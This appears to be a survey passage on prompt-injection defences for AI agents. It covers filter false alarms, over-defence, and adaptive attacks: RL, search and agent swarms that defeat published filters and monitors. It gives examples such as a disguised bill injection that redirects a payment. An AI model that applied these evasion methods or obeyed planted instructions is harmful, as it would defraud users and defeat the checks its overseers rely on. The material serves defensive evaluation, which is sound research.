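Liu chose each threshold using harmless texts from the benchmark under test, and notes that this favours the filters. A developer has to choose the threshold before the new data arrive. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) imitated that situation by setting three filters to allow 1% false positives on one collection of ordinary prompts and keeping those thresholds for everything else. ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of BIPIA's harmless documents and missed 65% to 69% of the injections planted in them. Across the three filters and all the attack sets, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

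Biswas also tried a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. It scored a planted instruction above a harmless document 91% of the time, but its scores for both were so low that the fixed threshold missed 80.5% of the attacks. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would have hidden this problem. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) applies one threshold to 16 benchmarks for the same reason.

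In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fixed the thresholds and test sets in advance. They trained three detectors on 27,093 texts: a simple word-count model and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They compared these with two released injection filters, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI, and with two models they treat as general safety filters, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3. The first two columns below give F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

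| Detector | F1, ordinary test | F1, new subjects | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless security text flagged | Reformatted harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 0.951 | 97% | 41% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 0.889 | 99% | 47% | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 0.960 | 99% | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 0.910 | 91% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 0.795 | 97% | 80% | 100% |
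| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 0.190 | 32% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 48% | 18% | 22% |

PromptGuard 2 had the largest drop in detection when the attacks appeared in medical, legal, financial and programming texts. Even on the ordinary test it had caught only 37% of attacks, probably in part because it defines an attack narrowly. Among the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, DistilBERT had the largest drop, almost entirely because it caught only 43.5% of attacks in programming texts. It caught at least 99% of those in the medical, legal and financial texts.

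The disguised attacks used digits in place of letters, look-alike characters and invisible characters. Shire and Kim's training data already contained all three tricks, so their detectors' high scores show only that the detectors could recognise familiar disguises. Akhi's filter was trained without encoded attacks, so its results give a better idea of how a detector handles an unfamiliar disguise.

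The harmless texts caused more trouble. Over-defence means blocking harmless input because it resembles an attack. To measure it, Shire and Kim collected 872 texts from public sources that discuss topics such as security or system prompts, and wrote another 600 to be as misleading as possible. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test, 31% of the collected texts and 48% of the purpose-written ones. Because these cases are deliberately hard, the last two rates don't predict false alarms in normal use, but a company whose staff discuss security all day would see many similar texts.

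A better threshold would not have solved this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each of their three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public texts. In one training run, DeBERTa scored about a third of all the hard harmless texts above 0.9. Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless training examples in the style of the ones they had written, but DeBERTa learned to recognise only that source of harmless text. Its false alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on the texts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public texts.

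Shire and Kim altered texts from the same hard harmless set by wrapping them in data formatting, placing them inside other text, or putting a line resembling a system instruction in front. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 81% of the altered texts, compared with 38% of the original set.

### Over-defence in fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues looked for over-defence in models fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign and in separate filters. They tried to vary one thing at a time in harmless prompts: the position of a task, the presence of words common in attacks, or the topic.

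The test for position put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and counted a refusal whenever the output contained no recognisable answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, refusals of the second question rose from 4% for plain Llama-3 to 90% with StruQ. Part of that 90% may be intended behaviour, because the Llama-3 prompt put the second question in a separate input field and StruQ trains models to disregard instructions in the data they receive. The prompt for Mistral, the other model, put both questions in the user's instruction. The SecAlign version of Mistral refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones, which is much better evidence that the model had learned to disregard whatever comes last.

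The evidence on trigger words is more mixed. Li and colleagues report that a single such word adds up to 50% to false refusals. Their largest increase, 49.4 points, is for a separate filter, LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of a general set of harmless prompts and 58.5% of a set of 113 sentences. Each of those sentences contains three trigger words, and the two sets also differ in other ways. Deleting the trigger words from the 113 sentences gives a cleaner comparison. It reduced the share flagged by ProtectAI v2 from 53.9% to 23.8%, and by PromptGuard 2 from 11.5% to 1.7%. LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so most of its false alarms had some other cause. Among the fine-tuned models, the rate on these sentences was at most 12 points above that of the undefended model.

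The third claim, that accuracy falls by up to 40% on topics outside the defence's training data, has the least support. The largest fall in the paper's results is 32.5 points, for Llama-3 with StruQ on MMLU. This is the average of an 8-point fall on first questions and a 57-point fall on second ones, so most of the loss comes from position. Li and colleagues also didn't test the models on familiar topics for comparison. Fine-tuning may well reduce general ability somewhat, but these figures don't separate that loss from the effect of topic.

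### Why misses and false alarms can share a cause

A filter that relies on a surface feature misses attacks that lack it and blocks harmless texts that have it, so collecting more attacks may reduce the number of missed attacks only by causing the filter to block more harmless texts.

This happened in Akhi's experiment. Akhi added 24 of the withheld attacks, 15 of them encoded, to the training set, then tested the filter on new encoded texts, half of them attacks and half harmless.

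| Encoded texts flagged | Before the 24 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless texts | 8.0% | 90.7% |

After training on 15 examples, the filter detected attacks in encodings it hadn't been trained on, but it did so by flagging encoded text almost regardless of what the text said. It now separated attacks from harmless texts less well than before. The training set contained no harmless encoded text, so nothing in it counted against flagging all encoded text. Akhi didn't test whether adding harmless encoded texts would fix the problem, and Shire and Kim's result suggests that they would have to resemble the harmless texts the filter receives in use.

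The same mistake can make a released filter look robust. ProtectAI v2 caught all 300 encoded attacks in Akhi's main test, but it also flagged 88% of the harmless encoded texts. On Fomin's data, a filter from the company deepset caught over 99.9% of injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. A high detection rate on attacks from a new source therefore means little without the false positive rate on harmless text of the same form. DistilBERT made the opposite error on Shire and Kim's programming texts, where it missed more than half of the attacks but flagged only 3% of the harmless texts.

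Some filters do work well on new data. Horizon-Labs was trained on inputs like those an agent receives, and Liu found no text copied from the three benchmarks in its training sources. At its default threshold it flagged none of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's, and it had the best detection rate of the fifteen filters on both. But Liu did not test it against attacks that adapt to it. The attacks planted in τ-bench came from a benchmark published in 2024, two years before the filter, and stayed the same whether or not the filter caught them. Liu therefore treats every detection rate in the study as an upper limit on how well the filter would do against someone trying to evade it.

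## What happens when the attacker optimises against the deployed defence?

Researchers met this problem earlier in image recognition, where small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. As Ma, Li and colleagues recount in *AutoDojo* (2026), many defended classifiers did well against fixed attacks, but Anish Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that they failed once someone adapted the attack to them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that algorithms needing little computation broke image defences far more reliably than any person could, whereas the algorithms for attacking language models have been slow and computationally intensive, and skilled people often do better. A prompt defence may therefore withstand an automated attack only because the attack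 was weak.

### The attack loop

Most adaptive attacks on language models repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, runs them against the defended system and scores the results. The attacker then selects the most promising candidates and uses them to update the next round of proposals. The attacker doesn't need to understand the defence, because blocked attacks score low and each round moves the search towards texts that get through.

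The score has to show more than success or failure. If a defence stops every early attempt, they all score zero, and the attacker has no reason to prefer one to another. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their search the target's replies and a score from 1 to 10 assigned by another language model. However, the attacker may find ways to raise a finer score without achieving the goal. Against StruQ, where the score depended on how likely the model was to print a set phrase, the attacker learned to repeat one string many times. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

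The loop has four main forms. In one, an attacker who has the model's weights uses gradients to estimate how swapping each token would change the probability of the wanted output. The best-known such method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. A token can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the estimates are rough, and Nasr and colleagues consider the method unreliable. Qiusi Zhan and colleagues (2025) still reached an ASR above 50% against each of eight defences for agents using variants of GCG. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted both GCG and TAP to AgentDojo and found that TAP did better, although it doesn't need the weights.

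In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model, and the update changes its weights. For each case, Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and the attacker received the target's output and its score after every attempt. Training then made the attacker more likely to repeat whatever had scored above average. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker the part of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

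A search improves a pool of candidate attacks without changing the attacker's weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and generated eight new variants at a time, with a limit of 800 queries per case.

People can follow the same loop. More than 500 did so in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, writing injections, watching the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revising their text.

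### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues (October 2025, later published at USENIX Security) attacked twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The rows below come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Automated attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
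| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to stop known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to obey one channel | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
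| Training | MetaSecAlign | Meta's successor to SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Classifies text | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Classifies text | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Compares the agent's run with a hidden second run | Search | 95% |
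| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel | Tests whether a model still returns a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Attacks on MELON show how much knowing the defence can help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. A search without any information about this design reached a 76% success rate, because some of its injections happened to work only in the original run. A search with full details of the design quickly produced injections that behaved differently if the task was a summary, and its success rate reached 95%.

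The trained models did no better than the prompt-based defences. In Chen and colleagues' tests of StruQ, the automated search succeeded at most 36% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried, usually by imitating system instructions, although its score included information about the model's output probabilities that an outside attacker might not have. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks was 2%, and the search raised this to 96%.

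Training did make attacks harder to find. The search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first successful injection against Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which Meta built MetaSecAlign, and 37 against MetaSecAlign itself. Most attackers could still easily make 37 queries.

The table below gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with each filter in front of it. The static column uses AgentDojo's standard attack, and the medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded.

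| Filter | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Three of the four filters already let through many static attacks, so only PIGuard shows the jump from zero attack success that the paper's headline suggests. PIGuard also held up best against the search, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would protect even this well at an acceptable false positive rate.

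The standard static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no filter, so any filter would get a perfect score in a static test on that model. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini alone, and adding PromptGuard did not change that rate.

The search had the advantage of receiving each filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have. Its successful injections are still informative because many looked like routine notes about company procedure, and a filter that reads such a note by itself would have trouble blocking it without also blocking genuine ones.

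Nasr and colleagues compared the search with human attackers on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario while the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios, and only one beat the search, with 75%. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models, but the contestants still produced 69 successful injections.

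### Evading filters that the attacker never saw

An attack can get past a filter without any feedback from it. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues demonstrated this in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) with RL-Hammer, a Llama-3.1-8B model they trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite the attack goals in InjecAgent. They rewarded each rewritten injection if the target model carried out the attacker's instruction.

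The attacker learned nothing from training against a well-defended target because almost every reward was zero. Wen and colleagues solved this by also training it against an easy target at the same time and giving partial credit for hijacking either one. Some tactics that worked on the easy target also worked on the harder one, and the attacker could then improve them. An attacker trained only on the easy target had a 0% attack success rate against GPT-4o, compared with 98% for one trained on both targets.

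Wen and colleagues then tested whether detectors would flag the learned injections. The detectors were two trained filters, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2, and GPT-4o-mini, a general language model used as a judge. The ASR column below appears to be for the target model without any detector, because its baseline figures match those for undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

| Injections | Caught by Prompt Guard 2 | Caught by ProtectAI v2 | Caught by LLM judge | ASR |
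|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 23% | 31% | 31% |
| Reinforced template | 100% | 98% | 100% | 46% |
| GCG | 80% | 100% | 99% | 32% |
| RL-Hammer | 16% | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| RL-Hammer, also rewarded for evading the judge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The two filters caught the reinforced template nearly every time but only about one in six of RL-Hammer's injections. Wen and colleagues trained the attacker against the agent, not against either filter, so this is ordinary distribution shift. Every learned injection worked on the target model, so about 84% would have both passed Prompt Guard 2 and succeeded, compared with none of the template attacks. Prompt Guard 2 also caught none of the plain requests, probably because its definition of an attack is narrow. The filters were therefore good at catching only one style of fixed attack.

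The judge did much better at first, catching 85% of the learned injections. Wen and colleagues then added evading the judge to the attacker's reward, which made the test one of adversarial shift. The judge's detection rate fell to zero, while ASR fell by only three points. Detection by the two trained filters also fell to zero, although the attacker wasn't rewarded for evading them.

### How much of the gap comes from adapting?

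Static and adaptive tests often differ in more than the attack, so the gap between their results can mislead. For example, the RETA paper (He et al.) tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and recorded the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

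The adaptive figure comes from 40 cases in which at least one simple static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, so one would expect a higher ASR there whatever the attacker did. The table, calculated from the paper's full results, includes the undefended model for comparison.

| Defence | Best static attack, 420 cases | Best adaptive attack, 40 cases | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
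| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 11.3 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 2.0 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 6.8 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 16.4 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 20.5 |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 24.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 26.3 |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 44.3 |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose by 11.3 points even with no defence to adapt to. Some of that rise may come from attacks adapting to the model itself and some from the choice of cases, and the data don't show how much each contributed. But the choice of cases doesn't easily explain why the ASR rose by 44 points for PIGuard and only 2 for Prompt Sandwiching, since all the defences faced the same 40 cases. The two filters had the largest rises, as one would expect if attackers can change the features that filters rely on. With PIGuard in place, the best adaptive attack succeeded in 20 of the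 40 cases, compared with 23 with no defence.

The adaptive figures may also be too low. If the selection rule held for all 40 cases, trying each of the simple static attacks in turn would have succeeded on every case against the undefended model, but the best adaptive attack succeeded on only 57.5%. The adaptive searches were evidently far from the worst case. The true gap could therefore be smaller than 20 points because of how the cases were selected, or larger because the adaptive attacks were weak. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would remove the uncertainty about selection, but only stronger adaptive attacks would reduce the uncertainty about attack strength.

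### What a less informed attacker can do

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test how well an attacker does with little information and few attempts. The attacker plants one text that must work across many user requests, doesn't know which defence is running, and learns only how often the text succeeded. In each of six iterations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, guesses what kind of defence it faces, and writes one new injection.

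On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, but AutoDojo reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 28.0%. AutoDojo also raised the ASR from 7.2% to 15.4% with ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter, a language model that deletes injected instructions from a text. The effect was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, where AutoDojo got past PIGuard and hijacked the agent in 4.6% of cases.

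PIGuard still lowered AutoDojo's ASR on GPT-4o-mini, which was 52.4% without any defence. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced benign utility by a quarter to a half, depending on the model.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants the money to go elsewhere. PIGuard scored each sentence of the bill separately and deleted the standard injection's instructions. AutoDojo's injection added lines to the bill, including a notice that the payment details had changed. None of its sentences addressed the agent or told it to do anything. PIGuard let the whole bill through, and the agent paid the attacker.

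This kind of disguise works best when the user's request lets the document's content determine what the agent does. Against GPT-4o-mini defended by PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user asked the agent to carry out whatever tasks it found in some content, and 17.3% when the user's request specified everything. The higher figure comes from only 24 cases, but the undefended model showed the same pattern under static attack.

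### Learning from failed attempts

Repeated attacks may succeed by chance or because the attacker learns from each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, separates these explanations. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept the full history, while the defender started each round without it.

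If the test had stopped after one round, the attack success rate would have been 0% for Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% for Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and all three were still rising. The models had no separate filter, so these rates measure their own resistance to attack.

On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues also gave 15 attempts to an attacker that couldn't see its earlier ones. It won none of its 36 contests, while an attacker that could see them won 13 of 36. At least for these attackers, most of the success therefore seems to come from the select and update steps. Part of the difference may arise because a model that can't see its earlier attempts keeps writing similar ones.

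Memory can also help the defender. In another test on three scenarios, ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could see the earlier rounds. A developer can't rely on this protection if the attacker can open a new session for each attempt, or if the attack arrives in documents that different users open.

Jain and colleagues also saved the successful sequences of attacks and replayed them. The sequences worked again 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two models. An adaptive attack becomes static once it is saved and published, and a new model may resist it even if that model is no harder to beat with a new adaptive attack.

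### Stronger attackers

Static benchmarks have become too easy for the latest models, and attacks saved from human contests are becoming too easy as well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from one large public contest work against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team asked in November 2026 whether this meant that prompt injection was solved.

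A swarm of 16 agents in eight teams replaces the single attacker. Each team starts with a different strategy, and the agents exchange notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent can test 20 injections, for 320 queries in total. An injection earns partial credit if the target calls the right tool with the wrong details, so the agents can tell when they are getting close.

The team tested the swarm on 100 scenarios. In each, the attacker tries to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user wanted to book a lesson. The table shows how many scenarios each model withstood when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the swarm.

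| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much more robust than the others, but it still failed in about a third of the scenarios at the full budget. In the same comparison, it withstood 150 queries in every scenario when three weaker Gemini models ran the swarm instead, so a developer who had only those attackers would have reported no failures.

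The swarm also succeeded more often when it could reuse strategies from earlier scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target withstood 150 queries in 35% of scenarios when the attackers had no stored strategies. When they started with none but saved each new strategy that worked, the target held out in only 5%. Most tests treat each case separately, so they miss this advantage, which a persistent attacker would have.

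These figures don't measure how often an attacker could harm a Gemini user. A model that records a blood pressure reading on a stranger's instructions might still refuse to send the stranger a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so they could measure whether a model obeys planted instructions separately from whether it recognises danger. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those protections on, a version of the swarm with GLM-5.3 as the attacker and a budget of 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

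### The effect of the query budget

The ASR of an adaptive attack depends on how many attempts the attacker had, and extra attempts stopped helping sooner in some studies than in others. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the swarm's ASR rose from 13% to 34% when the budget went from 150 to 320 queries. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries out of a possible 800. AutoDojo levelled off sooner still. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, its ASR was 26.0% after two iterations, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, although each iteration tests the new injection on several user requests and so requires several runs of the agent. A curve may also level off only because that particular attacker has stopped finding better attacks.

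Giving the attacker more information can make the attack less successful. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, AutoDojo's ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimiser favoured injections that got past the filter, but the agent then ignored them. Nasr and colleagues' search had similar information and did far better against PIGuard, but it also had many more queries, attacked other models and could tailor each injection to a single user request. The two results don't show which of these differences mattered most.

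An attack's name is also a poor guide to how strong a test was, because the same attack can be run with very different budgets. Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on 310 goals with eight attempts at each, and repeated this 40 times, for a total of about 99,000 injections. In contrast, He and colleagues gave RL-Hammer 80 queries per case. Against undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the original version had an ASR of 100% and the 80-query version had 5%. The benchmarks also differ, so the budget may not account for the whole difference, but withstanding the 80-query version does not show that a defence would withstand the original.

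Whether a developer should plan for an attacker with unlimited attempts is disputed, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the account. This protection is weaker when the defence is public. Anyone can download PIGuard or Prompt Guard 2, put it in front of a similar agent and test attacks privately for as long as they like, so the provider would see only the finished attack.

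## What is a diversity term in an adaptive attack, and how is it gamed?

Attack generators trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat one or a few strategies that already work, which researchers call mode collapse. RL-Hammer, the attacker that Wen and colleagues built, often succeeded by wrapping the same opening and closing sentences around each goal. Wen and colleagues remark that one could discard the trained model and paste those sentences around new goals by hand.

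Mode collapse matters little to someone who only wants to show that a defence can fail, because one working strategy is enough. It matters more to a developer who wants to know what else would get through, because an attacker may have written tens of thousands of injections but tried only a handful of strategies.

### How success leads to repetition

RL-Hammer learns by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). So does PISmith, another prompt injection attacker, which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, built to test strong defences. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of attacks. An attack earns a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the training program computes an advantage for each attack *i*:

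Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely.

RL-Hammer uses groups of eight. If one attack in a group succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful attack therefore gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. The update moves the attacker strongly towards the attack that worked.

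Now suppose that later in training, all eight attacks succeed with that same strategy. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and nothing in this group pushes the attacker to explore.

An attack that uses a new strategy is in an even worse position, because as long as the old strategy keeps working, the new one can be penalised for failing but gains nothing by succeeding. If seven attacks repeat the old strategy and succeed while an eighth uses a new one and fails, the eighth gets −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. If the eighth also succeeds, all eight get zero.

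*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) traces the problem to the objective. An attacker that maximises its average reward does as well by repeating one perfect attack as by writing a thousand different ones. The paper instead proposes training the attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with a reward of 1 would then appear twice as often as one with a reward of 0.5, and the attacker would keep producing both. *DiveR-CT* (2024) criticises an earlier method of this type for giving the attacker no incentive to search for kinds of attack it hasn't yet found.

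An attacker can also collapse before it has found a good attack. Nearly every early attack fails against a strong defence, and Yin and colleagues found that plain GRPO then trains the attacker to reuse the wording of the few that happened to succeed. As its attacks become more alike, the attacker is less likely to find a better one. Their plain GRPO attacker succeeded in only 5% of attempts against the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign.

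Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety jailbreak attacks lose as the attacker trains. In each of three runs, a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender took turns training for 12 rounds, and the attacker's reward counted only success. At regular checks, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request. By the final check, this distance had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. The attacks became less varied even though the defender kept training on the ones that had worked.

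In two of the runs, the spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling, so Tava could have concluded from a shorter experiment that training made the attacks more varied. The final figures may overstate the loss, because Tava decided when to stop after seeing that the spread had dropped, and because the attacks had grown longer, which tends to bring embeddings closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%, rather than 37% to 39%.

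### Adding a reward for difference

A diversity term is a part of an attacker's objective that rewards attacks for differing from one another or from earlier ones. *MJ* (2026), which presents an attacker for jailbreaks spread over several messages, gives a typical form:

new reward = r + λ · d · 1[r ≥ c]

Here *r* is the reward for success, *d* measures how much the attack differs from the rest of its group, and λ sets the weight given to *d*. The last factor is 1 if *r* reaches a threshold *c* and 0 otherwise, so a failed attack gets no reward for differing from the others.

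Suppose again that a group contains eight successful attacks, seven of them copies and one new. If *d* is 0 for the copies and 1 for the new attack, and λ is 0.5, each copy earns 1 and the new attack earns 1.5. With these rewards, the GRPO formula gives the new attack an advantage of 2.65 and each copy −0.38, so training now favours exploration. These are the same advantages as for a single success among eight attempts.

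In this example, even a weight λ of 0.01 would give practically the same advantages, because a smaller difference in reward also means a smaller standard deviation to divide by. Once every attack succeeds, a trivial difference between them can affect training as strongly as success did earlier. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by standardising the scores for success and for difference separately before applying the weights. It also sets a minimum for the standard deviation, so that dividing by it doesn't magnify small differences.

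A diversity term helps a tester check whether a defence blocks a whole region of attacks or only the ones someone found first. If the attacks spread out and still succeed, the defence had learned to stop only a few attacks. If a capable attacker with a large budget finds nothing new that works, that is some evidence that the defence covers a wider region. Both inferences depend on *d* measuring a difference that is relevant to the defence.

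The threshold and the weight both affect how strong the attacker is. Song and colleagues tested this on 30 harmful requests. Their full system succeeded at the first attempt 66.7% of the time. When they set the threshold to zero, so that barely effective attacks could also earn credit for being different, the diversity score rose from 0.26 to 0.32 but first-attempt success fell to 41.3%. When they varied the weight, the attacker succeeded at least once in five attempts on every request at a low weight, on 93.3% at the weight they adopted, and on 73.3% at about twice that weight. The drop from 100% to 93.3% is only two requests, so it may be noise, but the further drop to 73.3% is less likely to be.

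A tester can include a diversity term that has little effect. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested a defence that trains a model's internal activity on an attacked prompt to match its activity on a clean one. Their prompt injection attacker had a diversity penalty of 0.5, but it applied only to failed attacks that copied a supplied example word for word. They switched off another term, which compared each attack with the best one so far, because it pushed early training towards "be different" rather than "be effective". Their jailbreak attacker had no diversity term.

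These choices are reasonable for an attacker trying to break a defence once. But Shah and colleagues count a prompt injection case as broken if any of eight attacks succeeds, and eight near-copies of one attack would be a much weaker test than eight different ones.

### Where the idea came from

Diversity terms were in use by 2023, when Casper and colleagues included one in the reward of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. FLIRT, which Mehrabi and colleagues introduced that year, ranked its example attacks by a score that combined effectiveness, diversity and low toxicity. In early 2024, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues published *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, which borrowed from exploration research the idea of giving a learning system extra reward for reaching something new. They reported that their attacker covered more kinds of test case than earlier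 methods and was at least as effective.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced the same month, maintains variety with a grid instead of a term in the reward. Each cell stands for a combination of features, such as a subject and a style of attack, and holds the best prompt found so far. A new prompt can replace only the one in its own cell, so one strong attack can't displace all the rest. According to He and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues used this kind of grid in the search they ran against many of their twelve defences. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which features define the cells.

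*DiveR-CT* reports that novelty rewards based on an attacker's past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

Later that year, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model generate many different goals and then trained an attacker to pursue each one. The attacker scored well on the usual diversity measures, but when the team looked at its attacks, they found that it often relied on a fairly small set of tactics. They then let the attacker see its earlier attempts and rewarded it for succeeding with a different style or tactic.

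Beutel and colleagues noticed this before they began rewarding the attacker for differing from its own past attempts. So a diversity measure can mislead even when nobody is optimising against it, because it responds to something other than tactics.

### What the usual measures compare

Four measures of similarity are common. BLEU scores how many words and short phrases two texts share. BERTScore matches each word with the word closest in meaning in the other text, so it also recognises synonyms. Embedding similarity compares the embeddings of the two texts. The fourth measure is another language model's judgement of how alike the attacks are.

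All four depend on the whole text, including the attacker's goal and any names or account numbers. Song and colleagues estimated how much the goal contributes to embedding similarity, using 50 harmful requests, two lists of jailbreak strategies and two embedding models. Two attacks with the same request and the same strategy had an average similarity of about 0.7. Changing the strategy lowered this by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37, so the embeddings were much more sensitive to the request than to the strategy.

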